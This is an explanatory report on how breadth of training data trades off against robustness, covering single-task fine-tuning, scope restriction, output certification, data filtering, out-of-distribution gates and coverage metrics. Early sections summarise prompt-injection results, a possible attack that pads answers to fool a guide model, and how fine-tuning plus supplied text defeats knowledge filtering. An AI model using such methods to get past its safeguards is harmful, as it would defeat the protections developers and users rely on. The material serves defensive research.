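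Each resulting model keeps the broad knowledge of language from pretraining but can do only one job. Across seven tasks, including translation and detecting toxic comments, the models' output quality was within 2 percent of GPT-3.5-Turbo's. The best injection attacks succeeded 87 percent of the time against GPT-3.5-Turbo and less than 0.5 percent of the time against the single-task models. The researchers counted an attack as successful only if the output was exactly "HACKED", so their figures could miss partial successes. But when they read the outputs for one task, they found only four partial successes in 3,900 attempts.

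The developer needs a separate model for every instruction, so the method doesn't suit a chatbot whose users write their own. Narrow fine-tuning data can also make a model less robust to changed conditions. When the researchers fine-tuned a model on news articles that GPT-4 had invented, it did worse on real articles, which differed in format, style and length. Giving GPT-4 one real article to imitate largely fixed this. The method is not designed to stop adversarial examples or attacks that get a model to break rules it learned in training.

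In *Securing Large Language Models (LLMs) from Prompt Injection Attacks*, Suri and McCrae (2025) tested the idea against an automated tool that repeatedly varies and recombines injected instructions. They fine-tuned four models to summarise reviews of beauty products. They then tried 72 injections telling each model to add a word to its summary, and 72 telling it to give the date. The table shows the percentage that succeeded.

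| Model | Added the word | Gave the date | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 1.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 13.8 | 5.6 | 9.7 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 16.7 | 5.6 | 11.1 |
| Qwen 1.5, 4 billion parameters | 26.4 | 23.6 | 25.0 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 100 | 100 | 100 |

All four models had the same narrow fine-tuning, but only GPT-3.5-Turbo had already learned to follow instructions. Narrow fine-tuning alone therefore gave no protection, as Piet and colleagues had expected, although GPT-3.5-Turbo also differs from the other models in size and design. The success rates against the base models are higher than in the original study, partly because the test was looser and counted a normal summary with the extra word at the end as a successful attack.

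Some injections that mentioned programming made the base models write code instead of a summary. Suri and McCrae attributed such lapses to pretraining on web text, which is full of tutorials and code. If they are right, attackers can still exploit the broad pretraining that this design keeps. They also reported that models that wrote better summaries were easier to hijack, but this finding is based on only four models. GPT-3.5 had written the summaries used for training, which probably inflated GPT-3.5-Turbo's quality score.

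### Refusing requests outside the scope

A driving school's chatbot has to follow instructions, so its developer can't use a model that ignores them. He can instead try to make it answer questions about road signs and refuse everything else. Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*, compared several ways of doing this:

- a standing instruction to refuse requests outside the scope
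- supervised fine-tuning on examples of permitted requests with answers and prohibited requests with refusals
- preference training, which shows the model a better and a worse response to each request
- circuit breakers, a kind of fine-tuning that disrupts the model's internal activity on prohibited requests, so that it produces nonsense
- a probe, a small separate classifier that reads the model's internal activity and decides whether to refuse

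The table gives results for Mistral-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, with two scopes. One permitted six kinds of language task, such as summarising and judging the sentiment of reviews. The other permitted mathematics and working out the results of described functions. For each scope, the other's tasks served as examples of what to refuse. "Unseen" requests were of kinds that appeared in neither set, such as general questions. All figures are percentages.

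| Method | Language scope: permitted requests refused | Language scope: unseen requests refused | Mathematics scope: permitted requests refused | Mathematics scope: unseen requests refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standing instruction | 10 | 42 | 16 | 28 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 1 | 28 | 0 | 52 |
| Preference training | 1 | 54 | 1 | 78 |
| Circuit breakers | 10 | 79 | 16 | 96 |
| Probe | 19 | 91 | 4 | 93 |

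Every method except the standing instruction refused at least 95 percent of new requests of the kinds it had learned to refuse. Requests of unseen kinds were much harder to handle. Supervised fine-tuning let through about half or more of them but rarely refused a legitimate request, while the probe stopped most of them but refused up to a fifth of legitimate requests. These figures are averages over tasks that varied widely.

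Supervised fine-tuning worked better when the examples of prohibited requests covered more kinds of task. Yunis and colleagues kept the total number of examples the same, so the improvement came from the variety. To confine a model to a narrow scope, the developer may therefore need examples of many kinds of request outside that scope. The driving school would have to collect requests for recipes, poems and tax advice as well as questions about signs.

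In attacks where users could edit only their own requests, circuit breakers and the probe generally resisted better than supervised fine-tuning, but no method came close to stopping every attack.

### A guarantee about out-of-scope answers

Tests against known attacks can't show how a model will respond to new ones. *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) introduces a check on a model's answers with a mathematical guarantee. The check combines a capable general model, L, with a small guide model, G, trained only on text in the permitted domain.

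1. L writes an answer, y, to the user's prompt, x.
2. The system calculates L(y|x), the probability that L gives the answer after that prompt, and G(y), the probability that G gives it without seeing any prompt.
3. It releases the answer if log₂(L(y|x) / G(y)) ≤ kN, where N is the number of tokens in the answer and k is a threshold that the developer sets.
4. Otherwise L tries again, up to T times in all, after which the system declines to answer.

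For every prompt, the probability that the system gives a particular answer y is at most

2^(kN) × T × G(y)

On any one try, the system can release y only if L(y|x) is at most 2^(kN) × G(y), so the chance that L writes y and the system releases it is also at most 2^(kN) × G(y). With T tries, the chance is at most T times as high. The bound doesn't depend on the prompt x, so it also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet.

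Suppose k = 4, T = 1 and answers are 20 tokens long. If G gives each token of an off-topic answer a probability of 1/64, the bound is (16/64)^20, or about one in a trillion. If G gives each token of an on-topic answer a probability of 1/8, the bound is 2^20, which is more than 1 and so doesn't limit the answer's probability.

The guarantee applies to each answer separately, so it is narrower than it may sound. Emde and colleagues defined a domain certificate as a limit, ε, on the probability of each forbidden answer, but in practice they could check this only for a finite test set. They suggested that a company that receives ten requests a second and could tolerate one answer from its test set a year should aim for an ε of about 10⁻⁹. That would limit any one answer to about one appearance every three years. But if the test set had 1,000 answers, the guarantee would allow around 300 appearances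 a year in total, and there are vastly more than 1,000 possible off-topic answers.

In the medical experiment, the general model L was a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, and the guide G had 184 million. L scored 73.4 percent on a set of medical questions. When the system also had to release the correct written answer, the score fell to 66.7 percent with an ε of 10⁻⁵ and to 47.7 percent with an ε of 10⁻¹⁰. The guide alone performed much worse than the combined system, so the developer gains from keeping the broad model.

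The check can keep a system on topic but can't ensure that its answers are correct. A small guide may be unable to tell a sentence from a similar one with the opposite meaning, so the driving school's chatbot could still give the wrong speed limit. The guide also isn't given the question, so in an example from Emde and colleagues, a tax chatbot answers "Once a year" when somebody asks how often to shower.

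### Removing knowledge before training

Refusals and output checks leave a model's abilities in place, and anyone who can download the model can remove these safeguards. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues instead tried to prevent a model from acquiring dangerous knowledge. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on a full collection of text and others on versions filtered to remove material related to biological threats.

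The strictest filter removed every document containing at least two words from a list of suspicious terms. It removed 8.42 percent of documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.36 percent in a shorter final stage. A more selective version used a trained classifier to recheck the flagged documents in the final stage, and removed only 4.96 percent there. The filtering needed less than 1 percent of the computation used for training.

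All the models had the same design and trained on 550 billion tokens, so the comparison isolates the effect of subject range better than most experiments on breadth. The filtered models knew much less about the targeted biology, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. When the researchers tried to teach them the missing material, the filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, while earlier safeguards had typically failed within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breakers but did not restore the filtered knowledge.

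This is good evidence against premise 3, since the developer could remove one part of the training data and keep the benefit of the rest. However, the researchers used multiple-choice and similar tests to measure factual knowledge, not the ability to cause harm. Their models were also modest, and they trained the unfiltered one only until it answered about half of a set of four-option questions correctly.

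The filtered models could still use dangerous information if it was supplied in the prompt, for example by a search tool. Circuit breakers reduced this problem, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the relevant text. O'Brien and colleagues noted that the weakness could be useful to a company that keeps control of its model, because the company could give trusted users access to the missing information and withhold it from others.

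Filtering also requires control of pretraining, so the driving school can't use it on a model that someone else has already trained. It works only for knowledge the system doesn't need. For example, the developer of the British recogniser can't protect stop signs by removing them from the data.

### Rejecting unfamiliar inputs

An ordinary image classifier cannot reject an input. If the British recogniser has 50 classes, it will assign one of them to a photograph of a pizza. Out-of-distribution detection adds a gate that flags inputs too different from the training data for the model's answer to be reliable. Statistical tests can show that a whole batch of inputs has changed, but a gate must check each input as it arrives.

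A simple gate rejects an input when the model's confidence falls below a threshold. Abbasi, Rajabi and colleagues (2018), in *Controlling Over-generalization and its Effect on Adversarial Examples Generation and Detection*, argued that it is hard to find one threshold that catches many kinds of unfamiliar input without rejecting too many familiar ones. They instead gave the classifier an extra "dustbin" class and trained it to put unfamiliar images there.

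The examples for this class have to surround the familiar classes, or the classifier will learn to reject only some kinds of unfamiliar input. To choose them, the researchers showed candidate images to an ordinary classifier and counted how many it assigned to each class. A classifier trained on CIFAR-10 put most photographs of house numbers into five of its ten classes, so those photographs were a poor choice. It spread images from CIFAR-100, which has more kinds of object, more evenly. The researchers also blended pairs of similar images from different classes in equal parts to fill the space between the classes.

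The extra class slightly reduced accuracy on familiar images, but it also reduced the number of wrong answers, because the classifier rejected some images that it would otherwise have misread. The developer of the British recogniser could likewise use SCSC's foreign signs as examples of what to reject, but he would have to choose them carefully. A French give-way sign looks much like a British one, so training the recogniser to reject the French sign might also make it reject faded British signs.

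#### False alarms and misses

A stricter gate catches more unfamiliar inputs but rejects more familiar ones. At its best threshold, Emde and colleagues' medical system rejected 99 percent of off-topic answers and only 1 percent of on-topic ones. A lower threshold gave stronger guarantees but more false alarms.

Even a gate that accurate could raise mostly false alarms if unfamiliar inputs are rare. Suppose the recogniser sees 10,000 signs, of which 10 are unfamiliar. A gate with the same error rates would catch about 10 of those and reject about 100 ordinary signs, so more than nine in ten of its alarms would be false. How much a false alarm matters depends on what the system has to do next. A chatbot can apologise and suggest a telephone number, but a car that rejects a stop sign still has to decide whether to stop.

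### Attacks on the gate

An attacker facing a gate needs an input that passes it and still causes the model to make a mistake. Adversarial examples are well suited to this because they can be almost identical to familiar images. Even the handwritten digits with grey backgrounds were hard to detect by their distance from the training data.

Abbasi and colleagues reported that their extra class caught many adversarial examples designed on another network, although it was trained on none. An attacker with full access to the classifier has a better chance because he can search for an alteration that avoids the extra class. The researchers found that this search became harder but did not claim that it became impossible.

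Emde and colleagues described a possible attack on their guide model, in which the user asks the general model to begin its answer by repeating a string to which the guide assigns a very high probability. This raises G(y), so the system may release the rest of the answer. They thought the attack would be difficult, because the user sees only whether the system answers, and a guide trained only on medical text is unlikely to assign a high probability to detailed instructions for a crime.

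An attacker may also want the gate to reject a legitimate input. If a car ignores signs that it can't identify, a sticker that makes the gate reject a stop sign is as dangerous as one that makes the car read it as a speed limit. The rejection sticker may also be easier to design, because the attacker doesn't have to produce a particular wrong answer. If the car instead slows down for signs it can't identify, the attacker can cause delays but probably not a collision at full speed.

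Adding a gate may give less protection than one would expect from testing the gate and the recogniser separately. Suppose 10 percent of altered signs pass the gate and 10 percent fool the recogniser. If the two outcomes are independent, only 1 percent of altered signs will do both, but if the same alterations defeat both, the figure is 10 percent. The developer needs to test the gate and the recogniser together, against an attacker who knows about both.

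### Whether the trade-off remains

Premise 3 is false as a general claim. Developers can choose what a model learns from separately from what the finished system may do, and they have kept much of the benefit of broad training while removing some of the risk. The researchers found that filtering the biology data did not reduce unrelated abilities.

More often, the trade-off moves to the boundary of the permitted scope. If the British recogniser's gate is strict, it may reject the snow-covered signs that broad training was meant to help the model read. If the gate is lenient, it accepts more of the inputs that an attacker might try. The developer is usually still better off, because he can adjust the gate's threshold without retraining the model, and a refusal is often safer than a wrong answer.

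Restricting a model's scope protects least against attacks on the task itself. If a few strips of tape on a stop sign make the recogniser answer "speed limit", both the input and the answer are still within the permitted scope. The recogniser has few abilities beyond its task, so restricting it leaves an attacker with almost as much to use. The driving school's chatbot has many abilities that the school doesn't need, and restricting it could prevent most of their misuse.

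## How to measure what a training distribution covers

A developer has to know what the training data already covers before deciding which photographs to add or what a gate should reject. The developer can count what the data contains, list what is missing, score how varied it is, or measure how much it differs from the inputs the system receives in use. Each method can make data with serious gaps look adequate.

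### What the data contains

SCSC recommends starting with exploratory data analysis. The developer plots the marginal distribution of each feature, which is how often each of its values occurs regardless of the other features, then calculates correlations between pairs of features and draws scatter plots. For the British recogniser, the features might include the photograph's brightness, the size of the sign in it and the hour of the day.

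Marginal distributions can hide missing combinations. Suppose half of 1,000 photographs show speed limit signs and half were taken after dark. There might be 250 photographs of speed limit signs after dark, or none. A correlation coefficient would distinguish these cases, but it detects only straight-line relationships. If the developer photographed stop signs at noon and speed limit signs equally often at 6 am and 6 pm, the correlation between the hour and the type of sign would be zero, although the hour predicts the sign perfectly. A scatter plot would show the pattern.

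SCSC also suggests looking for typical examples, outliers and rare subclasses, possibly one class at a time. A photograph of a roadworker holding a stop sign, for example, can be ordinary for the whole collection but unusual for the stop sign class. An outlier may be a valuable rare case, a labelling mistake or a planted example, and someone usually has to look at it to find out which.

In *Sufficiency of training data*, Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson distinguish balanced data from complete data. Balance concerns the data set alone, for example whether each class has a similar number of examples, while completeness concerns how the examples are spread over the intended operational domain. A data set of 1,000 sunny photographs of each of 50 signs is balanced but far from complete.

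Developers can count only the features that somebody has recorded, and labels such as "rain" or "motorway" leave out a lot. *From Modalities to Propositions* (2026) describes a way to compare driving data sets using shared concepts such as road users, manoeuvres and weather. It reports rare combinations and gaps that ordinary metadata missed. For example, the protected left turns in one test set mostly involved stopping at lights, while another set also included cars that turned without stopping.

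*FailureAtlas* (2025) took things that the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 draws badly and measured how often they appear in a random sample of one million examples from its training data. A substantial fraction of the failures involved rare content. For the others, the paper suggests that poor-quality data, the training procedure or the difficulty of the subject might be responsible.

### What is missing

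Combinatorial coverage, a method from software testing, lists the gaps in a training distribution. *Combinatorial Coverage Difference Measurement* (Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker, 2021), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reports that one or two input values cause most software failures, and that progressively fewer failures need three or more. Testers can therefore find most faults by trying every pair of values, without trying every possible input.

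Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, applied the idea to training data. The developer chooses some factors, such as weather and light, and divides each into a few values. The coverage of a data set D is then

CCᵗ(D) = |Dᵗ| / |Uᵗ|

Here Uᵗ is the set of all valid combinations of t values from different factors, Dᵗ is the subset that appears in the data, and the bars denote the number of combinations in each set. For pairs, t = 2.

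Suppose the developer of the British recogniser chooses 4 kinds of weather (clear, rain, fog and snow), 3 levels of light (day, dusk and night) and 5 families of sign (warning, speed limit, priority, other prohibition and direction). There are 4 × 3 = 12 pairs of weather and light, 4 × 5 = 20 pairs of weather and sign, and 3 × 5 = 15 pairs of light and sign, for a total of 47 pairs. If 40 of them appear in the training photographs, coverage is 40/47, or 85 percent.

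| Factors | Possible pairs | Pairs present | Missing pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weather and light | 12 | 9 | Snow at dusk, snow at night, fog at night |
| Weather and sign | 20 | 16 | Snow with speed limit, priority, other prohibition and direction signs |
| Light and sign | 15 | 15 | None |

The seven missing pairs are much more informative than the 85 percent. Six of them are among the eight possible pairs with snow. The data shows snow only by day and only on warning signs, so the recogniser may learn the same shortcut as in the example of the Polish photographs. Seven gaps scattered across the table would give the same percentage but pose a different danger. Adding stop signs in snow would also raise the percentage by about two points, the same as adding direction signs in snow, although misreading a stop sign is far more dangerous.

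Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker make a similar point with an example of four factors that each have two values. The example covers 19 of the 24 possible pairs of values, or 79 percent, but for one pair of factors it includes only two of the four combinations. They therefore recommend looking at the worst-covered pair of factors as well as the total. In the road-sign example, that pair is weather and light, at 75 percent.

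Coverage of pairs can also hide missing triples. Weather, light and sign can combine in 4 × 3 × 5 = 60 ways. With the seven pairs missing, at most 41 of these can be present, so coverage of triples is at most 68 percent. It could be much lower, because 16 well-chosen photographs could include all 40 remaining pairs.

#### How often each combination appears

A software fault usually shows up the first time a test includes the right combination of inputs, but a model learns from repetition. A recogniser trained on 16 photographs would be useless, however many combinations they covered. Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025) therefore measured how often each combination appears in the training data, not only whether it does. In a pilot study with several older learning algorithms, uneven frequencies sometimes improved performance and sometimes reduced it, and adding more data did not necessarily reverse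 the reduction. The usual ways of ranking which features matter to a model did not predict where uneven frequencies would have an effect.

The developer could set a minimum, such as 200 photographs for each pair, but these results give no general rule for choosing it. *Explainable Validation and Feature Reduction in Machine Learning* (Badorf, Durso and colleagues, 2026) describes comparing the frequencies of combinations as a promising way to build data sets and validate models.

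#### Comparing two data sets

Instead of measuring a training set against every possible combination, a developer can measure it against the data that the model will meet. Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021) introduced a measure for this, set-difference combinatorial coverage. For a training set S and a target set T, it is

SDCCᵗ(T, S) = |Tᵗ \ Sᵗ| / |Tᵗ|

The numerator counts the combinations that appear in T but not in S, so the result is the share of the target's combinations that are missing from the training data. Swapping T and S generally gives a different result.

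*Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets* illustrates this with satellite images that a model had to sort by whether they contained an aircraft. One collection had 21,151 images from southern California, and the other had 10,849 from northern California. A model trained on the southern images lost accuracy on the northern ones, but a model trained on the northern images lost none on the southern ones. Lanus, Lee and Freeman gave the coverage figures in a 2024 talk with the same title as the paper by Cody and colleagues. The northern images contained 98 percent of the combinations in the southern ones, while the southern images contained only 88 percent of those in the northern ones. The set-difference score was therefore 2 percent for the model trained on northern images and 12 percent for the model trained on southern images, which was the one that lost accuracy.

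This shows that a larger collection is not necessarily broader. It is weaker evidence that coverage predicts performance, because it involves only one pair of regions.

#### A test with rotated digits

Cody and colleagues tested the measure more thoroughly on MNIST's handwritten digits. They trained a network on 9,000 upright digits and tested it on digits rotated by up to 90 degrees. They described each image by four factors: the digit, whether it contained a closed loop, how much ink it used, and where it fell on a map of 25 regions. The map came from an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct images.

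An image counted as covered if all of its six pairs of values had appeared in the training data.

| Rotation | Accuracy on all images | Test pairs missing from training | Training pairs missing from test | Accuracy on covered images | Accuracy on uncovered images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15° | 95% | 7% | 4% | 96% | 81% |
| 30° | 75% | 5% | 6% | 76% | 51% |
| 45° | 44% | 10% | 9% | 49% | 18% |
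| 60° | 27% | 7% | 15% | 31% | 10% |
| 75° | 20% | 7% | 25% | 24% | 9% |
| 90° | 17% | 9% | 28% | 21% | 9% |

The network did worse at every angle on images with at least one unfamiliar pair, so researchers can use the measure to identify hard test cases before running the model.

The overall scores are less encouraging, because the share of test pairs missing from training was 7 percent at both 15 and 75 degrees, although accuracy fell from 95 to 20 percent. Accuracy tracked the reverse measure, the share of training pairs missing from the test data. But a developer can't rely on that measure, because it would also be high for an easy test. A developer who tested the British recogniser only on sunny days would find most of the training pairs missing from the test, but the recogniser would probably do very well.

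Even the reverse measure stopped tracking accuracy when the researchers left out the map. The other three factors hardly change when a digit rotates, so a measure based on them could not detect the rotation. If a storm leaves half of Britain's road signs crooked, coverage of weather, light and sign family will similarly stay at 85 percent. *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems* (2024) notes that a set of combinations is complete only for the chosen categories.

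Experiments can help a developer choose the factors. Lanus, Lee and Freeman systematically left some conditions out of the training data for an aircraft detector. Gaps in terrain type and time of day had statistically significant effects on its performance, but gaps in the satellite's viewing angle did not. A developer could use such results to decide which gaps to fill first.

#### Filling the gaps

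In another experiment, Cody and colleagues compared a network trained on 9,000 digits rotated by 15 degrees with one trained on 12,000 digits rotated by 0, 15 or 30 degrees. They tested both on 30,000 digits at 30, 45 and 60 degrees. The two training sets scored almost the same on the set-difference measure, with 7.8 and 7.0 percent of test pairs missing. But 1,337 test images contained a pair missing from the first set and only 232 contained one missing from the second, because the second set's remaining gaps were in rare combinations. Overall accuracy was about 73 percent for the first network and 85 percent for the second. The second had a third more training images, and some of them were at one of the tested angles, so better coverage may not explain all of the improvement.

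Training only on images that fill gaps may not help. When the researchers fine-tuned the original network on uncovered images alone, it did no better on rotated digits. Adding 50 or 100 uncovered images to a random sample made the results worse, while adding images from the same regions of the map as the uncovered ones improved them. For the British recogniser, this would be a reason to collect ordinary snowy scenes as well as the pairs on the list.

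Developers also have to choose between filling gaps in their training data and collecting more of what they already have. *Radiomap Blind Prediction under Incomplete Observation* (2026) compares these options for a model that predicts radio signal strength, keeping the test conditions fixed. Covering the environments and transmitter set-ups in the test helped more than sampling familiar ones more densely. When the training data could cover only the test environments or only the test set-ups, covering the environments helped more.

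### How varied the data is

Combinatorial coverage requires a list of factors. A diversity score needs only a way of judging how similar two examples are. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, proposed a score that one can read as the effective number of different examples in a collection. The calculation has three steps:

1. Rate the similarity of every pair of examples, with 1 for identical ones, and write the ratings in a table K with n rows and n columns.
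2. Divide the table by n and find its eigenvalues, λ₁ to λₙ. These are numbers that add up to 1 and describe how the collection divides into groups of similar examples.
3. Calculate VS = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ).

If all the photographs are identical, one eigenvalue is 1, the rest are 0, and the score is 1. If none resembles any other, the score is n. Two photographs with a similarity of 0.5 have eigenvalues of 0.75 and 0.25 and a score of about 1.75.

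Suppose a developer has 90 identical photographs of a sign by day and 10 identical ones by night, with no similarity between the two kinds. The eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.1, and the score is only 1.38, although there are two kinds of photograph. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the score to a family of scores that differ in their sensitivity to rare items. A score of order 0.1 gives 1.90, close to the true number of kinds. A score of infinite order gives 1.11, because it depends only on the largest group. The paper recommends a low order for measuring diversity and the infinite order for detecting duplicates.

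Data can score high without suiting the task, because the formula doesn't take the operational domain into account. A collection divided equally between signs by day and signs by night scores 2. If the developer replaces a third of it with identical photographs of a cow, so that each of the three kinds makes up a third of the collection, the score rises to 3. Mislabelled or planted photographs could also raise it.

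The score also depends on how the developer defines similarity. Comparing average colours makes a red stop sign and a red bus look alike, while comparing shapes may make the same stop sign by day and by night count as a duplicate. A claim that a data set is "diverse" is therefore meaningless unless the developer says in what respect it is diverse and how he measured it. For the recogniser, he could choose a similarity function that responds to weather and light, then calculate the score separately for each type of sign.

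### How far the training data is from the data in use

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures the distance between two collections, such as the training photographs and last month's photographs from the road. It also starts from the similarity of pairs. Leaving out technicalities, the estimate is

MMD² = a + b − 2c

where a is the average similarity between two different training photographs, b is the same for photographs from the road, and c is the average similarity between a training photograph and one from the road. If a = 0.6, b = 0.5 and c = 0.4, the result is 0.3. If both collections come from the same distribution, a, b and c should be about equal and the result close to 0.

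To check whether chance could explain the distance, the developer can pool the photographs, repeatedly split them at random into two groups of the original sizes, and recalculate the distance each time. If only 3 of 1,000 random splits give a distance as large as the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation.

Another method is to train a classifier to tell the two collections apart. The developer trains it on half of each collection and tests it on the rest. If the test set has equal numbers from each, a classifier that found no difference would be right about half the time. If the classifier correctly classifies 120 of 200 test photographs, guessing would do that well less than 1 percent of the time.

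A classifier of this kind may succeed by using a difference that doesn't matter, such as the metal markers on Zech and colleagues' X-rays.

#### Which detectors work best

In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared ways of detecting distribution shift. They altered images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, for example by adding noise, rotating them or removing most of one class, and counted how often each method detected the shift. The table gives the percentage of shifts detected with different numbers of images from the altered set.

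| Method | 10 images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tests on the model's own output probabilities | 19 | 47 | 70 | 79 |
| MMD on images compressed by an untrained network | 20 | 43 | 61 | Not tested |
| Separate tests on every pixel | 3 | 36 | 54 | 72 |
| Classifier trained to tell the collections apart | 1 | 21 | 51 | 67 |

The best method overall, and one of the simplest, runs the recogniser on both collections and checks whether the probabilities it gives to each class differ. A developer can add this check to an existing model without training anything new, but it will not detect a shift that leaves the model's outputs unchanged.

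All the methods did poorly when only some of the images had changed. When a shift affected 10 percent of the images, the best method detected it only 25 percent of the time with 100 images and 66 percent of the time with 10,000. A month of photographs from the road could therefore pass the test even if it had snowed heavily on several days. The comparison is old and used small images, so these percentages are a poor guide to how current detectors would perform on a real road.

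#### Harmless and harmful shifts

The tests also detected harmless differences. Rabanser and colleagues found a statistically significant difference between MNIST's own training and test sets, which are supposed to be alike. The sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right. They classed this difference as harmless because its effect was so small. In another case, they trained a model on photographs of objects taken from one side and tested it on photographs taken from the other. The tests correctly detected the difference, but the model did just as well on the new photographs.

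To separate harmful shifts from harmless ones, the researchers suggested having a person label the new images that the classifier most confidently identifies as new, then checking the model's accuracy on them. This required labelling between 0.1% and 1% of the images. The recogniser's developer could do the same with a few dozen photographs from the road each month.

### When the distributions should not match

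Data can change its meaning without changing its statistics. SCSC gives the example of numbers spread symmetrically around zero. If somebody reverses the sign of every number, the distribution stays the same, but each number now means the opposite. The same could happen with road signs if a faulty camera mirrored every image and "turn left" and "turn right" signs were equally common. A test that compared only the images would not detect the change, yet the recogniser would read every arrow the wrong way round. To find the fault, the developer would have to check some of the photographs against correct labels.

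SCSC also warns against simply comparing the frequencies in training with those in use, because developers often make them differ on purpose. They may add adversarial examples or generate extra examples of rare but important events. If snow affects 1 percent of British driving but 10 percent of the training photographs, any sensitive test will detect the difference. A developer who removed snowy photographs until the data passed the test would make the recogniser worse.

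He can instead test whether the snowy photographs in training resemble those from the road. Or he can reweight the training data before the comparison, giving each snowy photograph a weight of 0.01/0.10 = 0.1 and each of the others a weight of 0.99/0.90 = 1.1, which restores the frequencies of ordinary driving. Either way, he needs a record of which examples he added and why.

A model is supposed to generalise to inputs that don't exactly match its training data. SCSC suggests that a model may be better suited to inputs inside the convex hull of its training data, which is the smallest region without dents or holes that contains all the examples. But this region can include large areas with no examples. If the training photographs are all either very bright or very dark, a photograph taken at dusk lies between them and so inside the hull, even though the training data contains nothing like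 it.

### Measuring resistance to attack

None of these measures indicates how easily an attacker could fool the model. An attacker who changes each pixel of a photograph by 1/255 does not change the weather, light or sign family, so combinatorial coverage stays the same. Similarly, a stop sign with a small yellow square on it counts as an ordinary stop sign unless "yellow square" is one of the factors.

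Li and colleagues objected that most of the possible combinations of values inside a network come from adversarial inputs, not natural ones. Cody and colleagues replied that set-difference coverage compares only combinations that occur in real data. This answers the objection, but it also means the measure ignores the combinations an attacker would create.

Tests for distribution shift can detect some attacks. The best method in *Failing Loudly* detected collections containing FGSM examples 83 percent of the time when it had 1,000 images. But at least a tenth of the images in those collections were adversarial, whereas a real attacker may need to alter only one sign. Rabanser and colleagues also said they were not offering a defence against worst-case attacks. A method that reduces each image to a few numbers gives the same result for many different images, so an attacker could look for a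 harmful image that produces the same numbers as an ordinary one.

Developers therefore also need to measure robust accuracy, and an average over the whole test set is not enough. They can use the same factors as for coverage and report robust accuracy for each region of the operational domain. The following figures are invented.

| Region | Share of test photographs | Training photographs | Accuracy | Robust accuracy |
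| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clear, by day | 90% | 45,000 | 99% | 62% |
| Rain, at night | 9% | 4,700 | 97% | 45% |
| Snow, by day | 1% | 300 | 96% | 12% |
| All | 100% | 50,000 | 99% | 60% |

The average robust accuracy is 60 percent, almost the same as for clear days, because most of the photographs were taken on clear days. An attacker who can choose when to act would wait for snow. This weakness is hard to see in the ordinary accuracy figures, as it was with the digits on grey backgrounds.

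The developer should use the same strong attack, with the same limit, in every region so that the results are comparable. He also needs enough test photographs in each region. If robust accuracy is about 60 percent, an estimate from 20 photographs could easily be 21 points too high or too low, and reducing this error to 5 points takes about 370. The 20 pairs of weather and sign in the earlier example would therefore need about 7,400 photographs, which can also serve for the other 27 pairs if he spreads them evenly.

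He should also report robust accuracy by distance from the training data, because the named factors may miss an important difference. He can measure the distances as Zhang and colleagues did, sort the test set into about five groups from nearest to farthest, and attack each group. If robust accuracy falls steadily with distance, more varied data or a stricter gate might help. But distance was a poor guide to the grey backgrounds, so it can't replace a table of named conditions.

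A detailed table of weak regions would also help an attacker. Lanus, Lee and Freeman proposed research into whether an adversary could use gaps in coverage to direct a poisoning attack and whether this would reduce the number of planted examples needed. If photographs of snowy stop signs are rare in the training data, a few mislabelled ones might have a large effect, so the developer should check the origin of these photographs most carefully.

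## What developers should present to justify their choice

Developers who have measured what their data covers still have to convince others, such as regulators or customers, that they chose the right breadth. Safety engineers usually do this with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in particular conditions. Published guidance describes most of the evidence developers need, but it generally treats changing conditions and attacks separately.

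### The four data properties and AMLAS

Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson proposed that training data should be relevant, accurate, balanced and complete. Relevant data resembles the inputs the system will receive in use, and accurate data has correct measurements and labels.

Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, built these properties into AMLAS, a six-stage method for constructing a safety case for a machine-learning component. They illustrated it with a hypothetical detector that has to find stop signs on UK roads:

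1. The engineers require the detector to find any stop sign on the car's path in 95 percent of video frames within 80 metres.
2. They translate this and their other safety requirements into a minimum score on a standard measure of object detection.
3. They require the detector to reach that score across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, light, obstruction and damage to the sign.
4. They work out what the data must contain for this to be possible.

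The resulting data requirements include equal numbers of each sign in the Highway Code and images of every viable combination of conditions. The images in the example come from Germany, so the developers remove signs that don't apply in the UK. They also merge some rare wildlife warnings into one class, discard surplus speed limit signs and add synthetic images of heavy rain.

The requirement to cover every combination is very demanding. In the example, rain, fog and glare have four levels each, and light, obstruction and damage have three each, which makes 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations, though some may be impossible. Photographing each of 50 classes once in every combination would take 86,400 photographs, and the British recogniser's training set has only 50,000. Its developer would have to explain which combinations he left out, or settle for covering every pair of conditions.

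The example also requires every sign in the images to be one found on UK roads. This rules out SCSC's suggestion of adding foreign signs to make a British recogniser more robust. Neither text offers an experiment to settle this. The developer could allow foreign signs in the training images but not in the test images, and see whether they improve the results on British roads.

AMLAS covers changing conditions but not attackers. Paterson and colleagues define robustness as performing well on inputs that differ from the training data but are similar to it. Ashmore and colleagues use a weaker definition on their page about the sufficiency of training data, requiring only that performance on test data is not much worse than on training data. A recogniser could meet both definitions even if anyone could fool it with tape.

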